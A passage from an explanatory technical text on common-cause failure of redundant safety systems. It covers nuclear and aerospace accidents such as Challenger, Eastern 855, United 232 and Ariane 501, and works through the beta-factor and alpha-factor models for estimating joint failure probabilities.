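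One cause disabled nearly everything, but a better estimate of how often diesels fail together would not have predicted it. O'Connor notes in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* that the plant's risk model would already have covered such an event under earthquakes. The larger mistake was in the first term, the height of the waves the plant might face. The second term mattered too, because watertight rooms or switchboards on higher ground could have preserved some power after the flood.

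### Predicted and observed accident rates

By March 1979, US commercial reactors had run for around 400 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2%. EPRI allowed that the rate might be too low by a factor of up to 4, which would raise the chance to about 8%. Three Mile Island was therefore evidence against the study, and stronger evidence against EPRI's view that the study was pessimistic, but a single accident is weak evidence about a rate.

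In 1982, researchers at Oak Ridge reviewed incident reports from US plants for the NRC, covering 1969 to 1979. They picked out incidents that could have been the start of a serious accident and estimated how likely each had been to end in severe core damage. This method captures some dependence because failures that happened together in an incident are already in the data. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the study's rate for core melts. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the estimate was about 30 times too high. That correction would bring it down to between one and three times the study's figure, well within the study's factor of five.

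Three Mile Island probably contributed a good deal to the Oak Ridge result, since one accident in 400 reactor-years is already a rate of 2.5 per 1,000. At the lower end of the Oak Ridge range, a fleet of 100 reactors would suffer severe core damage about every six years, but US plants have had no such accident since 1979. Changes the industry made after Three Mile Island may explain some of the difference, so it is hard to say how wrong the estimate was for the plants of the 1970s.

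The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the rate predicted in 1975, one core melt would be expected in that time. Three accidents have melted cores at large power reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima.

| | Core melts per 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 |
| Oak Ridge precursor estimate, 1982 (severe core damage) | 34 to 90 |
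| The same, with the industry's correction | 1 to 3 |
| Observed worldwide, counting accidents | 3 |
| Observed worldwide, counting reactors | 5 |

The last two rows differ because Fukushima was one accident in three reactors. Someone who treats the five melted cores as independent events will calculate about a 1 in 270 chance of so many at the 1975 rate, and will probably reject that rate. With three accidents, the chance is about 8%. The second calculation is better because a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. Chernobyl is also a doubtful test, because the study covered only US types of water-cooled reactor. Excluding it leaves two accidents, and the chance rises to as much as 26%. However, a stricter count would include several early reactors that melted small amounts of fuel, as Fermi 1 in Michigan did in 1966. The record suggests that the study's figure was too low by a factor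 of perhaps two to five, but does not establish this.

Little of that shortfall came from redundant components failing together more often than the analysts assumed. A hazard that the plant's designers had underestimated caused the Fukushima accident. At Three Mile Island, operators misunderstood a type of leak that the study had considered important. At Chernobyl, operators ran a test on an unstable reactor after switching off some of its safety systems. Salem shows that a failure like the one Epler described could happen in a real plant, but no large power reactor has yet lost its core that way.

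## Aerospace: redundant parts lost to one cause

Redundant components have also failed together in spacecraft and airliners, and official investigators have published detailed accounts of several such accidents.

### How NASA dropped risk assessment and took it up again

After the Minuteman project, Boeing used fault trees to design commercial aircraft. According to *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, NASA hired Boeing after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and a fault tree for the whole Apollo system followed. The nuclear industry adopted the technique in the 1970s and developed it further.

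NASA meanwhile lost interest in calculating probabilities. Its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* (2002) attributes this to an early Apollo calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. For the Space Shuttle, NASA relied instead on a list of critical parts. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a part was "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill someone, and "Criticality 1R" if it had a backup and both would have to fail to have that effect. The categories did not indicate how likely a part and its backup were to fail together.

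NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. By then the nuclear industry had done most of the work on common-cause failure, and spacecraft analysts still use parameters from nuclear plants.

### Challenger: two seals in one joint

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between two segments of the right-hand solid-fuel booster. Two rubber O-rings sealed each such joint, and the second was meant to hold the gas if the first failed.

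The contractor, Morton Thiokol, originally proposed a more diverse design, with two seals in different positions. It argued that these gave better redundancy because different manufacturing tolerances controlled each seal and the two responded differently to assembly. With NASA's agreement, it replaced them with two seals of the same type, partly because this made the booster much easier to put together.

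In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The joint opened, although engineers had expected the pressure to close it and squeeze the O-rings harder. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center concluded that the second ring could lose contact with the metal, and in 1979 they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". NASA still classified the joint as 1R in 1980, but acknowledged in the same list entry that nobody could verify the second seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum.

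After more tests, Marshall removed the R, for "redundant", from the joint's 1R rating on 17 December 1982. NASA's rules required redundancy in such a system, so in March 1983 managers approved a waiver to keep flying. Several of them later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had still expected the second seal to work unless the parts fit unusually badly. Some documents still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

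All of this analysis concerned the shape of the joint and left out temperature, although cold rubber springs back slowly and may not keep a widening gap sealed. The joint was at about 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger took off, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). On that earlier flight, soot had blown past a joint's first seal and heat had reached the second.

The commission's table of earlier flights shows more frequent heating or damage at the seals between booster segments when the joints were colder, though the launches were few. NASA had raised the pressure of its leak test on these joints, which may have made damage more common by blowing holes in the putty that shielded the seals. Of the 15 launches after that change, all four with joint temperatures below 65°F showed heating or damage at these seals, compared with two of the 11 warmer launches.

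The shared cause was a joint that opened under pressure on a cold morning. The coupling factors were the common location, material and type of seal. A third O-ring in the same joint would have been exposed to the same cold and widening gap.

### A thousandfold disagreement

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers ranging from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the very low ones. Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in such a loss, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers were much closer.

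Each booster had three joints between its segments, which makes six per launch. Suppose each O-ring had a 1 in 770 chance of failing. If the two rings in a joint failed independently, the chance of a leak somewhere would be about 1 in 100,000. If the second ring never helped, the chance would be about 1 in 130. These figures nearly match the two ends of Feynman's range, but the match doesn't prove that multiplying the rings' failure probabilities caused the gap.

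But there is no sign that managers reached their figure in this way. Feynman quotes a NASA document from 1985 that contrasts "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment" and asserts that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". He also found a similar gap over the Shuttle's main engines, which had no connection with the O-rings:

| Source of estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
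|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Counting past failures would have given a better estimate of the boosters' failure rate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. These rates are for whole rockets, so they already include the effects of any dependence between parts, and using them would not have required a model of common-cause failure.

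Managers also misread the warnings. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. Officials also took earlier successful flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F.

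Assuming independence therefore probably explains little of the thousandfold gap. It mattered more in the decision to keep flying, because managers who trusted the second seal had less reason to worry about damage to the first. It was not the only mistake behind that decision. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the Shuttle programme, accepted that NASA could not rely on the second seal, but told the commission he had expected the first "to always be there".

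### Eastern 855: three engines and one night's maintenance

On 5 May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people on board. It could fly safely on two of its three engines, but all three were leaking oil.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, traced the cause to the previous night's maintenance. Each engine had a removable magnetic plug that collected metal particles from the oil to warn of wear. The plug had two O-rings, either of which could hold the oil in. According to the NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), mechanics usually took replacement plugs, with the rings already on, from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one mechanic drew three plugs from the stockroom. These came without rings, in sealed packages tagged as serviceable.

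He fitted two of them by feel, and a colleague fitted the third. Neither checked for rings, although the work card told them to fit new ones. They then turned each engine over for about ten seconds and saw no leak. Eastern later found that a leak took about twenty seconds to appear.

The mechanics left out six seals because of one mistaken assumption. The coupling factor was maintenance, since they repeated the same task on the same night with parts from the same source. Having a second mechanic did not help because he trusted the same tags as the first.

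During the flight, the middle engine's oil pressure fell, so the crew shut it down and turned back. Then the gauges showed no oil in any engine. The crew told air traffic control that the chance that all three had lost their oil was "almost nil", and the captain later put it at "one in millions". They looked instead for an electrical fault that could affect all the gauges, and learned that the oil-quantity gauges shared a power supply. They had considered a common cause for the readings but not for the leaks, which the NTSB thought logical given what the crew knew. The other two engines soon stopped. The aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the middle engine and landed in Miami. Nobody was hurt.

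The airline's records allow a rough check on the captain's figure. Eastern had changed more than 100,000 plugs since October 1981 and had 12 earlier incidents with plugs or their seals, none of which stopped more than one engine. That is about one incident per 8,000 changes. If errors on three engines were independent, all three would occur together about once in 580 billion overnight services. It happened once in roughly 33,000. One event can't establish the true rate, but that uncertainty is too small to explain such a large difference.

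The earlier incidents were also a warning. After the first few, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had Eastern revise its work card. When more followed, the FAA's inspector blamed individual mechanics. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) says the FAA treated the incidents as "unique, disconnected events". Yet the general foreman knew of no mechanic who routinely replaced the rings, so the fault was in how the whole shop worked.

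### United 232: three hydraulic systems in one tail

The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and any one of them was enough to fly and land the aircraft. There was no manual backup. On 19 July 1989 a metal disk in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 burst at 37,000 feet, and all three systems lost their fluid. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, one of them a month later.

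To guard against flying debris, the designers had run the first system down the left side of the fuselage and the third down the right, and had kept some pipes clear of places where engine fragments might go. But all three systems had to reach the control surfaces in the tail. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) describes how fragments cut the pipes of the first and third systems in the right half of the tailplane. The second system's pumps were attached to the engine that had burst, just below the fan, and the force of the failure tore parts of that system away.

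The hydraulic systems were lost partly because they shared a location and partly because one of them depended on the engine that failed. The NRC's definition of a common-cause failure would probably exclude this case because the problem began outside the hydraulic systems, but that distinction doesn't matter to a designer who needs one system to survive.

The probability of losing everything to a hazard is the probability of the hazard times the probability that it disables everything. The mistake here was in the second term. Disk bursts were a known hazard. Between 1976 and 1983, airliners worldwide had about 200 engine failures in which parts escaped from the casing. Disks failed in 52 of these, and 15 of the 52 did significant or severe damage to the aircraft. But the manufacturer, the FAA and United had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control so remote that pilots needed no procedure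 for it.

The NTSB saw no inherent advantage in adding a fourth hydraulic system. A Boeing 747 with four had crashed in Japan in 1985 after a structural failure in the tail drained them all. The board instead recommended research on backup controls with a different source of power. The FAA also required a valve on the DC-10 that would shut off the tail section of the third hydraulic system after such a burst, keeping fluid in the rest of that system.

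### Ariane 5: two computers with the same program

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which measured its movements and orientation. One was active and the other ran as a standby. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby at once. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units stopped about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, and the rocket veered off course and exploded.

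The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces this to the software trying to convert a number to a format too small to hold it. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its developers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor, because they believed these could not grow too large. One of them did on Ariane 5's trajectory. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the project had kept it for commonality with the older rocket.

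The two units had identical hardware and software and were measuring the same flight. Once one had failed for this reason, the other was practically certain to fail too, and better electronics would not have prevented either failure.

The error need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the theory that a random hardware fault had caused it and the other unit would take over. The design therefore assumed that the two units would fail independently. The inquiry board noted that this requirement switched off two healthy units, which could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. It recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

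A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the problem, but nobody ran one. Using two different programs might have prevented the failure, although experiments with separately written software, discussed later, give reason for caution.

### Showing independence in aircraft certification

The FAA's main rule on aircraft systems, revised in 2024, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. FAA guidance interprets "extremely improbable" as at most about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could demonstrate a rate that low, so manufacturers rely on fault trees and multiply the probabilities of individual failures.

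Suppose a function has three channels and each fails once in 1,000 flights. The product rule gives one total failure in a billion flights. If just one in 1,000 of a channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other two, total failure happens once in a million flights, 1,000 times as often. The product rule's result is therefore usable only if the manufacturer can justify treating the failures as independent.

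The usual method is common-cause analysis, as set out in ARP4761A (2023), a standard from the engineering society SAE International. It has three parts:

- **Zonal analysis** goes through the aircraft compartment by compartment. Analysts look for equipment that could damage its neighbours, for example by leaking or overheating, and for places where redundant systems run close together.
- **Particular-risk analysis** starts from an event such as an engine burst, a tyre burst, a bird strike or lightning. Analysts work out everything that the event could damage at once.
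- **Common-mode analysis** starts from the AND gates in the fault tree. For each one, analysts ask whether the inputs share a design, software, a manufacturing process, a maintenance procedure or anything else that could defeat them together.

Two of the four accidents involved spacecraft, which these rules do not cover, but the same questions apply to them:

| Accident | Redundant parts | What they shared | Analysis most likely to find it |
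|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Two O-rings | Joint, material, temperature | Common-mode |
| Eastern 855 | Three engines | Maintenance task, night, source of parts | Common-mode |
| United 232 | Three hydraulic systems | Location in the tail | Particular-risk, zonal |
| Ariane 501 | Two inertial units | Software, flight data | Common-mode |

Maintenance rules now address the Eastern case. On twin-engined airliners that fly far from any airport, US airlines must generally avoid working on the same critical system of both engines during one visit. If they cannot avoid it, they must use a different mechanic for each engine or have a second qualified person supervise, and in either case test the work afterward. Eastern had used two mechanics and a test, so the protection this fallback gives depends on how good the test is.

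An analysis also depends on its assumptions about the hazard. In March 1988, nearly twenty years after the first large engines of this kind entered service, the FAA published guidance on engine bursts. The agency assumed that a disk would break into three pieces and that only one would hit the aircraft. The NTSB found that the damage to United 232 did not match the guidance's predictions. It also pointed out that the aircraft manufacturer depended on the engine manufacturer for data on fragments, and that a company trying to sell an engine might underestimate the danger.

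Independence does not have to be perfect. A 1997 revision of that guidance accepts up to a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe if a third of a disk breaks away in a random direction. This limit on a conditional probability, the second term of the hazard product, gives designers a definite target.

Aircraft analysts usually stop once they have removed each shared cause they can identify or argued that it is acceptable. They don't normally add a figure for the causes they have missed, whereas nuclear analysts add one, which they need a model to estimate.

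## The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the oldest widely used model for estimating the effect of unidentified shared causes. Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, set it out in a 1974 report and a 1975 conference paper. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) counts 20 versions, including the original, and calls the model the de facto standard because IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems, recommends it.

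Fleming divided a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that a shared cause inflicts on the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction in the second category. If a component fails with probability q, then

independent part = (1 − β)q

shared part = βq

Two parallel trains can both fail in two ways. Each can fail independently on the same occasion, or one shared cause can disable both:

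P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)q)² + βq

In a fault tree, the shared cause becomes a cut set with a single member, like the one valve that carried both pumps' water to the launch pad. The formula is approximate because it double-counts the rare cases in which the shared cause occurs and the components also fail independently.

Suppose each train fails on 1% of demands (q = 0.01) and a tenth of these failures are shared (β = 0.1). The independent part of q is 0.009 and the shared part is 0.001. The probability that both trains fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.00108, and almost all of it comes from the shared part. This is nearly eleven times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives.

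With n trains, only the first term changes, to ((1 − β)q)ⁿ:

| Number of trains | All fail, product rule | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.001000 |

Adding trains of the same kind brings the total failure probability closer to the shared part, βq, but never below it. With three trains, the product rule underestimates that probability by a factor of a thousand.

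For rare failures, β nearly equals the correlation coefficient between the failures of two components. A β of 0.05 therefore makes a double failure of the two pumps about six times as likely as under independence, as did the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier.

### What a third train is worth

An engineer with two trains could add a third, buy better components or remove some of what the trains have in common. The model gives very different returns for these:

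| Change to the two-train system | All trains fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00108 | – |
| Add a third train | 0.00100 | 7% |
| Halve β to 0.05 | 0.00059 | 45% |
| Halve q to 0.005 | 0.00052 | 52% |
| Halve both | 0.00027 | 75% |

If failures were independent, adding a third train would be by far the best choice. It would make total failure 100 times less likely, while halving q would make it only four times less likely.

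A third train helps more when the components are unreliable or few of their failures are shared. The shared term exceeds the independent term roughly when β exceeds q. If q and β are both 0.1, a third train lowers the failure probability from 0.018 to 0.011, a reduction of about 40%. High redundancy therefore helps least with the reliable equipment that designers usually choose for safety systems.

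### Estimating β from failure counts

The simplest estimate of β needs only two counts from the records of two-train systems: n₁, the number of events in which one component failed, and n₂, the number in which both did. Each double event contains two component failures, so

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

With 90 single events and 5 double ones, there are 100 component failures, of which 10 are shared, and β is 0.1.

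This formula assumes that technicians test both trains on the same occasion. If they stagger the tests and check the second train only when the first has failed, the estimate becomes

β = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

and the same records give 5/95, or about 0.053. The two formulas differ because the schedules provide different numbers of chances to find a shared failure. Ten thousand tests of single pumps make 5,000 occasions if technicians test the pumps in pairs, so 5 double failures imply a shared failure probability of 0.001. If they test one pump at a time, there are nearly 10,000 occasions, and the same 5 failures imply half that probability. NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) points out that industry-wide records seldom show how each plant ran its tests. Analysts have to assume one schedule or the other, and the choice changes the answer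 by a factor of about two.

If standby pumps fail between tests rather than when they are started, staggering the tests halves the time that a shared fault can stay hidden. The lower β in the second formula then reflects a real benefit at the plant under study, whatever test schedule the plants in the records followed.

The number of tests cancels out in both formulas. This made the model practical, because plants reported failures much more consistently than they reported successful tests. An analyst could take q from a plant's own records and β from the whole industry's, which contain many more double failures. NRC also observed that estimates of β did not seem to vary much between very different types of component.

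### Typical values

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests a β of 0.1 as a "presumably conservative" value for a first pass. The analyst gives every group of similar components this β, solves the fault trees and then studies in detail the groups that matter to the result. According to Rausand, the checklist in IEC 61508 produces values from 0.005 to 0.05 for the electronics that decide whether to act, and from 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Recent US nuclear data fall within these ranges. Wishart and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 2% of failures in groups of two disable both components, which corresponds to a β of 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the testing schedule.

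For components with q = 0.01, these values raise the probability of total failure above the product rule's figure by the following factors:

| β | Two trains | Three trains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.5 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 3 | about 200 |
| 0.1 | 11 | about 1,000 |

The lowest β on the checklist makes little difference for two trains, but for three trains even that value makes the product rule wrong by a factor of about fifty.

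### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, a cause disables either one component or all of them, but real causes often disable only some. The corrosion at Limerick 1 affected twelve of fourteen relief valves, and only about one in seven of the common-cause events in the NRC's database up to 2005 was complete. This matters more in larger groups, because a cause that disables two valves disables all of a pair but only a quarter of a group of eight. Suppose that β is 0.1 for the eight valves, but that only a tenth of each valve's shared failures belong to events that disable all eight. The true floor is then a tenth of βq, and extra valves help more than the model predicts. The NRC found the model only slightly pessimistic in some cases for up to three or four trains, but generally too pessimistic beyond that. Govardhan Rao and colleagues take a stricter view and consider it suitable for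 low redundancy, such as two trains of which one must work. They report that for more redundant systems it predicts lower reliability than operators observe.

The beta-factor model can also be too optimistic if the system needs more than one train. Take four pumps, each with q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, in a plant that needs three of them, and suppose that every shared cause disables exactly two. Any such event fails the system. Each pump has a shared failure probability of 0.001, and each event disables only half the pumps, so the events must have a total probability of 0.002. The beta-factor model puts this total at 0.001, half the true figure. The IAEA expects partial failures to contribute little to the risk of core damage in most cases, but advises analysts to check this whenever they use a model that leaves them out.

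Another assumption is that the components are alike, with one q and one β for the whole group. Suppose a motor-driven pump fails on 1% of demands and a turbine-driven pump on 5%. With β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 if the analyst uses the motor-driven pump's q and 0.005 if the analyst uses the turbine-driven pump's. The 0.005 figure would mean that half of the motor-driven pump's failures also disable the turbine-driven pump.

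Analysts usually avoid this problem by leaving diverse components out of the common-cause group, which sets β to zero. The IAEA gives this as the general rule for fully diverse components, but warns about diverse machines that contain identical parts. Diverse machines without identical parts may still share a process. Analysts assessing risk at the Surry plant in Virginia found that steam could stop all three auxiliary feedwater pumps, two driven by motors and one by a turbine. They put this in the fault tree as a separate event. Neither a β measured on identical pumps nor a β of zero would have been a sound estimate for such a group.

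The most consequential assumption may be that β stays the same when q improves. This holds if an improvement reduces every kind of failure in the same proportion. But suppose that better bearings halve the independent failures and leave the shared ones unchanged. The independent part falls from 0.009 to 0.0045 and the shared part stays at 0.001, so q falls to 0.0055 and β rises to 0.18. The pair's failure probability is now 0.00102, only slightly lower than the earlier 0.00108. An analyst who measures the new q but keeps the old β will calculate 0.00057 and overestimate the improvement.

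Rausand criticises the model for an error that arises when engineers reduce shared failures. If an analyst lowers β but leaves q unchanged, the independent part, (1 − β)q, rises, even though removing a common cause does not create independent faults. Rausand notes that users can correct for this but often forget to. The C-factor model avoids the error by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the independent ones, so that reducing them lowers the total. The error is usually small. If engineers remove half the shared failures in the two-train example, the correct result is 0.00058, while halving β gives 0.00059.

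### One crude parameter or an implicit zero

An analyst who rejects the model for these reasons and multiplies the failure probabilities instead is in effect setting β to zero. For similar equipment maintained by the same crew, zero is nearly always a worse guess than 0.1. If the true value is 0.03 and q is 0.01, then with two trains, using 0.1 overestimates the system's failure probability by a factor of 2.7, and using zero underestimates it by a factor of 3.9. With three trains, these factors become 3.3 and about 300.

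A more elaborate model may matter less than good data. The IAEA cites two exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, in which the choice of common-cause model proved unimportant as long as analysts used consistent data. The agency still recommends more general models, which allow for partial failures.

A crude β is harder to justify when comparing designs. Using 0.1 for every group is enough to show that a fourth train would add little, but not whether separate rooms would help more than separate maintenance crews, because β is the same in both cases. To compare those options, the analyst has to estimate how β depends on the design, usually by scoring the plant's defences.

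### Limits on the reliability that a plant may claim

The model's floor depends on estimates of q and β, and either could be too low. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore also sets a direct limit on the reliability that an operator can claim for a redundant system. Under its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020), claims that allow for common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. ONR describes this as its judgement of the best figure that current data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, it may expect one in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

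If four trains each fail once in 100 demands, the product rule gives a joint failure probability of one in 100 million. The lowest probability an operator could claim is 1,000 times higher, or one in 100,000. ONR would consider a lower figure in exceptional cases, if accumulated good data made a strong case for it.

ONR's guide for inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), calls the limit a "cut-off" and gives a typical range of one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The cut-off applies to a single system however much redundancy or diversity it contains. The guide adds that extra trains can do harm. For example, each additional relief valve is another that might open when it should not.

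The upper end of this range is generous by the standards of the beta-factor model. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.02, the model's floor is already one in 5,000. To reach one in 100,000 with the same β, each train could fail no more than once in 2,000 demands. The cut-off therefore matters most for very reliable components, or where an analyst has argued for a very low β. It stays fixed even when a more optimistic input lowers the model's floor.

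The figure may soon disappear from the principles themselves. In the 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the principle on common-cause failure gives no figure. It states that reliability is limited by the possibility of such failures, "not by the number of redundant trains". According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026.

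Both the 2014 principles and the draft advise operators to add an independent system that works differently if one system cannot be reliable enough. For faults that occur more than once in 1,000 years, the inspectors' guide generally requires at least two diverse systems. The operator can then multiply the failure probabilities of whole systems but, as in aircraft certification, must justify treating their failures as independent. ONR asks operators to show, where practicable, that the two systems' parts do not come from the same subcontractor. The guide also cites Fukushima, where one event disrupted all the safety systems despite their diversity and separation.

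## The alpha-factor model and partial failures

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every component in the group, so the model cannot represent an event that stops two pumps out of three. The basic parameter model includes such partial failures by defining Qₖ, for a common-cause group of m components, as the probability of an event that fails k particular components and no others.

### Deriving the failure probability of a three-pump system

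Stott and colleagues explain the model with a group of three components, which could be pumps A, B and C. Pump A can fail alone, together with B, together with C, or together with both. If the pumps are similar enough to treat as interchangeable, each fails alone with probability Q₁, each pair fails together with probability Q₂, and all three fail together with probability Q₃. The total failure probability of pump A, Qₜ, is then

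Qₜ = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

Q₂ counts twice because A belongs to two pairs.

Suppose that the plant needs two of the three pumps, so the system fails when any two fail. There are seven minimal cut sets. Three of them are pairs of independent failures (A and B, A and C, B and C), each with probability Q₁². Another three are single events that each disable one pair, with probability Q₂ each. The last is the event that disables all three pumps. Adding them up gives

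P(at least two fail) ≈ 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃

If one pump is enough, the system fails only when all three do:

P(all three fail) ≈ Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃

Double failures matter much less here. An event that disables two pumps now fails the system only if the third pump fails independently, so Q₂ appears multiplied by Q₁.

In principle, one shared cause could disable A and B while another disables A and C. Stott and colleagues doubt that such combinations make sense, and the model can exclude them by definition, so that each failure of A has only one cause. Excluding them drops the term 3Q₂², which is negligible when shared failures are rare.

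The same reasoning works for larger groups. Let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a group of m, each component belongs to C(m − 1, k − 1) different sets of size k, so

Qₜ = the sum of C(m − 1, k − 1) × Qₖ, for k from 1 to m

To estimate Qₖ directly, an analyst would divide the number of events of size k by the number of chances for such an event to happen. If technicians test the whole group on N occasions and find nₖ events of size k, then

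Qₖ = nₖ / [C(m, k) × N]

The trouble is N. The NRC's database records failures but not demands, so analysts would have to reconstruct N from plant records.

### From event counts to probabilities

Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu introduced the alpha-factor model in 1987. The alpha factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in a group that involve exactly k components:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

As with β, the number of tests cancels out, because doubling it would roughly double every count and leave the fractions the same. The analyst estimates Qₜ separately, and the alphas only divide it among events of different sizes. O’Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, call the model one of the most widely adopted, and the NRC supports it with its database and software.

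An alpha is a fraction of failure events, whereas β is a fraction of failed components when technicians test both trains together. The earlier records of 90 single failures and 5 double failures gave a β of 0.1, but they give an α₂ of 5/95, or about 0.053.

The conversion from alphas to probabilities depends on how technicians test the equipment. If they test the whole group on the same occasion ("non-staggered" testing), the formula is

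Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Qₜ

where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ, the average number of components that fail per event. An event of size k contains k component failures, so its share of those failures is kαₖ/αₜ. Dividing by C(m − 1, k − 1) spreads that share over all the sets of size k to which a given component belongs.

Under staggered testing, technicians test one component at a time and check the others only if it fails. Each event then begins with one failed test, whatever its size, so αₖ is already the right share of Qₜ:

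Qₖ = [1 / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × αₖ × Qₜ

Suppose the records of three-pump groups contain 90 single failures, 6 double and 4 triple, and each pump fails on 1% of demands. The alphas are then 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and αₜ is 1.14.

| | Non-staggered | Staggered |
|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | 0.0079 | 0.0090 |
| Q₂ | 0.00053 | 0.00030 |
| Q₃ | 0.00105 | 0.00040 |
| At least two fail | 0.0028 | 0.0015 |
| All three fail | 0.00107 | 0.00041 |

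The product rule gives 0.0003 for at least two failures and 0.000001 for three. In a plant that needs two pumps, double failures account for more than half of the system's failure probability under either schedule.

### An auxiliary feedwater system

NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guidelines on common-cause modelling, applies the alpha-factor model to an auxiliary feedwater system with three pumps, their valves and a single water tank. Closed valves blocked this kind of system at Three Mile Island.

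Each pump has a total failure probability of 0.00165. The value of α₃ is 0.0479, which means that about one failure event in 21 disables all three pumps. The guidelines use the staggered formula, and C(2, 2) is 1, so

Q₃ = 0.0479 × 0.00165 ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻⁵

The probability that all three pumps fail independently is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. This is less than 0.00165 cubed, which is 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, because Q₁ excludes failures due to shared causes. A shared failure of two pumps combined with an independent failure of the third adds less than 1% to Q₃. Total failure is therefore about 26,000 times as likely to result from common causes as from coincidence.

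Applying the same procedure to the valves brings the failure probability of the whole system to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and common causes account for over 93% of it. Independent failures add up to about a fifteenth of the total, so an analyst who ignored common causes would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of about 15. The guidelines give the error as two orders of magnitude, which their own tables do not support.

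The water tank explains most of the discrepancy. It has no twin, so it cannot take part in a common-cause failure, and its contribution is the same in both calculations. If the tank is left out of both, the ratio rises to about 65, which is closer to two orders of magnitude. Together with the system total, these ratios imply roughly the following breakdown:

| Source of system failure | Probability | Share of total | Share if common causes are ignored |
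|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failures of valves | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 54% | – |
| Shared failures of pumps | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% | – |
| Water tank | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 78% |
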